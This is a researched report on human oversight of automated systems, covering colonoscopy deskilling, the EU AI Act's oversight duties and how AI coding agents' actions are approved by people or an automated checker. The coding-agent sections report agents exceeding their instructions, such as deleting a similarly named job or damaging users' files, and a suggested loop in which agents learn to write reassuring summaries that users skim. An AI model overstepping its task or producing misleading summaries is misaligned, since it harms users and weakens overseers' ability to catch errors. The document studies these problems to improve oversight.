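Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practise. The most discussed medical evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

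Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

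Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Doctors who examine almost twice as many patients may look less carefully at each, and the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took. The detection rate fell most in the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the decline could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

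The results on AI days add to the doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but no more than before the centres had it. Such software has raised detection in many randomised trials, so either the doctors' attention had declined too much for the software to make up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection on all days.

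Budzyń and colleagues also point out that in trials comparing AI with unaided doctors, the same doctors often do both kinds of examination. If using AI makes them less attentive when they work without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, detection in the second period was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but the rate with AI was no higher than the rate in the first period.

A prospective Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

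| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also got no benefit from the software and may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

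Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is removed. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, since three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

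Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose a more benign reading in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may give more attention to other parts, such as inspecting folds of the bowel that are hard to see. This shift becomes dangerous if a hospital does not preserve the skills it will need when the tool fails or misleads. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

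Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measurements of doctors' performance with and without it. Hospitals could get those measurements by alternating days with and without AI, as the Polish centres did. They would also need to record how long each inspection takes and keep the workload steady, which the Polish centres could not do that winter.

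## The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or identifies people by their faces, and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act requires organisations to enable overseers to catch errors, but its oversight rules don't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

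### What builders and users must do

Article 14 covers the provider, which is the company that develops the system. In the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, a provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. They must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

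| What the overseer must be able to do | What this mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Information, training and time |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Information and training |
| Interpret its output correctly | Information and training |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
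| Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Authority and a working control |

Overseers need their employer's permission to use the stop button that a provider supplies. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that advisers could formally override the algorithm, but had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

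The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A manager who banned overrides would find it hard to show that the overseers had the necessary authority. Neither article mentions how much time a reviewer should have. "Support" presumably includes enough time, but an employer who allows 20 seconds per job application might interpret it differently.

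The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16% of false matches (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair rejects 84% of them, along with nearly 10% of true matches. The second reviewer adds little if the same resemblance fools both. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can have especially serious consequences.

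### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates for the two main groups of systems:

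| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without complying with Article 14. But many companies update their software so often that they may soon make a significant change.

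Article 14 does not apply directly to some products. The amendments moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" training.

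The EU justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. A harmonised standard turns the law's general wording into specifications, and a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are developing the standards in a joint committee. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* listed human oversight among the subjects still being worked on.

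The standards bodies have tried to speed this up. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well, with any comments left for the next version. At a meeting the following month, the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations work. This matters because the standard may largely determine what "effective" oversight means in practice. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying both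 articles.

### Who must prevent automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias but not the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. They found almost nothing in the drafting history to explain the choice.

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control other causes of the bias, such as workload, staffing and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 plausibly obliges deployers to address the bias too, since it says overseers must have the "necessary" training and support. But Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a deployer could argue that preventing it is the provider's job.

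Awareness may also do little to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't fulfill the duty just by putting a warning on the login screen, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the warning works. The experiments support them. Teaching people about automation bias in a flight simulator did not reduce their errors of omission, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Conversely, a lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

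A provider worried about fines might instead make overseers too suspicious, for example by attaching a note of doubt to every output. The false alarms would then burden the deployer and harm any applicant whom a reviewer wrongly turned down. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes in order to keep decisions in human hands. That position is coherent, but a wrongly rejected applicant may not care whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

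### How could anyone prove a breach?

Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision can't prove that an overseer lacked it, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier consider recreating a workplace as an experiment after something has gone wrong too slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely instead on psychologists who examine the conditions of the work, including the instructions overseers received and the times recorded in the logs. If the logs showed that a reviewer had confirmed hundreds of loan refusals within four seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that the reviewer had read the applications.

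The right decision can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair. The ratio alone doesn't determine whether the selection is discriminatory under EU law. It is also unreliable with so few applicants, because picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

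Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so the oversight duty changes as knowledge improves. Their "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt legislators would impose the cost of testing for every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper.

Proof would be easier if organisations ran such tests before anything went wrong. Suppose a bank's reviewers catch 80% of planted errors when they assess loan applications unaided. If they catch only 25 of 50 when they can see the AI's recommendations, instead of the expected 40, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The test would show that the bank's oversight was weaker than the bank might claim, though it would not prove that automation bias caused any particular refusal. To test for discrimination,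 where people dispute the right answer, the bank could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decisions differ.

### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, has tested whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues published the study in 2025, and EDPS summarises it. The study included field experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and lending. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others decided without them. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. They also held interviews and workshops.

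The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, so their oversight did not selectively remove discrimination. An overseer who rejects a fifth of all recommendations, whether fair or unfair, changes some results but does no better than chance at choosing which ones to reject. Under such oversight, an employer that wants fair decisions needs a system that is already fair.

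There are at least two possible reasons. Employees tended to put their company's interests, stated or inferred, ahead of fairness. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a better interface would not correct it. The professionals may also have been unable to see the discrimination, because a recommendation to reject one woman with an average CV looks unremarkable. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions about men and women.

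An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing some overseers the selection rates for each group and telling others that fairness is the priority. If seeing the rates alone made a large difference, organisations should move part of the job from the person who approves each case to someone who reviews the statistics every month.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) included the Joint Research Centre's findings in its 2025 guidance on overseeing automated decisions. The guidance, which is not a legal interpretation of the Act, also lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or misleading, each with an example. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and systems interact, and three concern how people behave.

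| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems will work only in the conditions their designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| Systems will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI's suggestion was wrong |
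| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm behind British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Poland's employment offices |
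| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
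| Operators are able to do it | The Tempe crash |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian officials sent out automated welfare debt notices without proper review |

These examples show only that the assumptions can fail. Radiologists with AI outperformed standard screening in the Swedish trial, and explanations have helped people in some experiments, so the sixth and eighth assumptions are wrong only as general rules. The 737 MAX is also an odd example of misplaced trust between people and machines. EDPS describes pilots who came to distrust MCAS, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know it existed.

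Article 14 avoids some of these assumptions by explicitly recognising automation bias and requiring a way to override the system. But it says that oversight should reduce risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements. This comes close to the ninth assumption, because it leaves people with the problems the designers could not solve, as in Bainbridge's account of industrial plants.

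### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these expect of them. As a result, he argued, the rules give governments false reassurance and help them justify algorithms they ought to fix or abandon.

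Suppose a city wants to use software to decide who loses a benefit, and residents object that the software is unreliable. The city promises that a caseworker will approve every decision, and the opposition fades. If the caseworkers then approve almost everything, the public has accepted software that is no more accurate than before.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that this has happened. EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the tool were right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it equally often. To judge the officers, an auditor would need to know whether they disagreed in the right cases.

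Green also worries that when a person has formally approved a decision, the company that sold the system and the agency that bought it can both blame that person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no criminal charges against Uber. The operator had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had also removed safeguards.

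Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had both problems. It compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them out without proper review because policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Blaming these employees alone would leave the targets in place. When an operator misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants the organisation to ask why its system produced so many alerts and why its procedures did not help, rather than why the operator didn't stop the failure.

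### What can be said in favour of oversight

The Act addresses part of Green's objection by placing its duties on companies and public bodies rather than the individual overseer. Organisations also can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, because under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

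A provider may be able to avoid the oversight requirement by assessing its own system as not high-risk. It can do this if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway the person making it, and that no authority has to check the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale.

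European data protection law offers some protection against token reviewers because it generally prohibits important decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether a lender's decision relied decisively on an automated score, even though a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated in law even if the organisation had complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. To argue that a decision was not solely automated, a company may therefore have to show that its human reviewer made a real contribution.

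Human reviewers are also useful when people challenge decisions. A reviewer who misses most errors when working alone may easily correct one when an applicant writes, "You have counted my sister's debt as mine." The applicant has information that neither the reviewer nor the system had, and knows where to look. Article 26 supports this by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. But appeals help only those who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it. A rejected job applicant rarely sees the other applications, so may never suspect discrimination.

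Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust" would spread accountability more widely. As EDPS summarises it, organisations would have to justify using an automated system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of testing their oversight, and people could challenge the decisions in court. This would make it harder for an organisation to shift blame onto one employee, although a committee can also approve everything without much thought.

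### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. His position is compatible with Article 14 if regulators read "effectively" as requiring organisations to demonstrate that their oversight works. The disagreement is mainly over whether to trust oversight until it fails or to require evidence first. Requiring evidence first seems better for serious decisions, given how often professionals in experiments have missed errors.

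This will not be easy to turn into a routine inspection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to requirements such as awareness of automation bias. An inspector can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but has to observe people at work to learn whether they would press it at the right time.

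Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A lender could similarly insert flawed loan recommendations among the real ones its reviewers see, provided it removed them before they affected a customer. It would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers rejected.

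The EDPS also recommends outside audits and reviewing samples of past decisions, with more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling takes little work, but it finds mistakes only after they have affected someone. It can also miss errors concentrated in a small group, so the sample needs enough cases from each group to show a difference in error rates.

A regulator could ask for the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate, along with the system's error rate, and work out whether the reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. The organisation would need to repeat the test after major updates, since a better system may no longer benefit from the same reviewer.

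## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a programmer's computer as well as write text. The programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug in a login page. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, receives the result, and chooses the next action. One request can lead to hundreds of actions. Most are harmless, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

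The person who asked for the work usually also oversees it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode with far fewer approval requests. The agent can read and search files without asking, and do whatever the user's rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers keep a history of changes and can restore earlier versions. A second language model, the checker, allows or blocks other actions, including most commands to the operating system.

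Many of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log came from an agent doing more than its user wanted. For example, one user said "cancel my job" without specifying which one, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like sensible attempts to finish the task.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention among people who must approve many requests. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering article, and 97% according to a later one. These rates don't prove inattention, since most commands were probably safe. Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive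 sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Some programmers admit to being inattentive when they approve an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

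Careful reading may not help much if the prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The same study analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. But reports of harm can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

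### People against an automated checker

In August 2026, a week before making auto mode the default for many subscribers, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with its checker. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

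The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had backed up the checker, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the checker's alone. People might do better in that role if they had fewer prompts to read, but the experiment didn't test this.

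About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The checker's catch rate stayed flat. The decline resembles those in older monitoring experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

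### The missing false-alarm rates

A fair comparison also needs false-alarm rates. The August article doesn't give them, but Anthropic's engineering article has figures for an earlier version of the checker. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

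Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts, so if nearly all commands are harmless, users wrongly reject at most about 3% of the harmless ones. Combining that rate with the testers' 13.6% hit rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 for people, compared with about 3.6 for the earlier checker. Even if people wrongly rejected only one harmless command in 1,000, their d′ would be about 2. These estimates mix different people and different commands, but the gap is so wide that the checker was probably better than people at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and not just more likely to flag any command.

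The checker's false alarms also cause little disruption. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The testers had little to lose. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a command, since it might delete a week of their work, and they know which folders matter. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for them. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes tend to fit the task and so may be harder to notice.

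Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hope for this result, because it was justifying a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment compared auto mode with people clicking through prompts in a long session, not with careful review. Anthropic wrote in the engineering article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems their customers rely on.

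Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude sessions that the system didn't flag.

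People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second relied on automated review. A third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

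The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Judging by Yan's figures, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, at least as much as automated review did. These people had only 18 decisions to make, each about an everyday consequence, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. In Anthropic's study, testers saw one bad command among possibly dozens of routine ones. The share of bad actions a person catches therefore seems to depend heavily on how many prompts they see and how often something is wrong.

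Yan's result also casts doubt on the idea that people can avoid fatigue by setting rules once. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They approved more than the people who had set no rules, though it is unclear why. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

### Plans and single actions

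Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent shows them. Plans are far less frequent than commands and describe the work in ordinary language. Users can also judge a plan against what they want, which they know better than any checker does.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they want that, but the checker can only infer it from what they have written.

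Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that people are better at catching danger in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. A plan may also leave out the step that later causes damage, or the agent may not follow the plan. To compare the two kinds of review, an experiment would have to show some people a harmful step in a plan and others the same step in a permission prompt, then count how many in each group noticed it and how many rejected safe plans or commands.

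A third option is to judge what a command does instead of how it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that have the same request and command, but the tool that the command runs is dangerous in one task and harmless in the other. Approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms. A system that ran the command and then judged its observed effects reduced both, and blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Running the command first is practical only where someone can contain or undo its effects, so it would not work for an email to a customer.

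### What developers actually check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out plans with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the outcome. Waiting until the end to check may work less well now that agents work for hours.

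Some developers read every line of code, but many used shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan if the plan looked good, and that the code was correct if it passed its tests. They also skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and tended to trust the agent most when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The last shortcut is still worrying, because developers check unfamiliar code the least even though they are less able to recognise mistakes in it.

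Developers who check an agent's code carefully may not check the actions that produced it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts, which is a likelier explanation than that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

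### When the code looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether passing tests make people miss errors. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the built-in checks fail and came with a comment that identified the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

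Participants readily found the visible defects, but fixed only 10 of 36 silent ones (28%) in the first half of the experiment. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second half. Their confidence hardly changed and poorly predicted whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

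Few of these failures came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 attempts with a silent defect:

| What participants did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

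Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The most common reason they missed defects was that their checks were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero, but running the supplied example might not reveal it. In five attempts, participants had a result on the screen that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

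Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but drivers in a simulator also relaxed as soon as the automation worked again.

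The experiment used short exercises with planted defects, and participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The overall rates therefore can't be applied to professional software. The finding that people run checks that could not have revealed the error is more likely to hold elsewhere, because large projects have even more things to check.

### Better displays of an agent's work

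If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used an agent that answers questions by operating a web browser, not a coding agent, but both are difficult to oversee because people must review a long series of actions.

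The first study used the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although they took longer with the list and the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

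In the third study, researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the detailed log and compared this display with the log alone. New participants were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the log alone, which is no meaningful difference. Judging by the reported averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small difference came from two false alarms with the log alone. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log alone. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

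The new display therefore saved some time without improving detection, and may have made undetected mistakes more convincing. Its green tick marks could be one reason, because a tick appeared beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Participants did value the list of assumptions, which showed where the agent had made a choice on their behalf. This list is narrower and more useful than a full account of the agent's actions.

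### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than its user can follow, so the user starts to approve them out of habit. The user also loses practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would.

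Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that the industrial plants Bainbridge described did not have. AI companies train and evaluate their agents partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward agents for producing reassuring summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make users even less critical, and their approvals would then make the training data worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in an agent now in use.

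The evidence for the rest of their argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. A lasting loss of skill is harder to establish, and the studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies have conflicting results. The link between programming skill and catching silent defects suggests that such a loss would matter. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is only that person's impression.

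Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | Users review a finished batch of related changes together; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors, or watch for reviews getting shorter while approvals stay constant |
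| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the work without AI and practise evaluating its output |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long jobs |
| Role design | The person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval |

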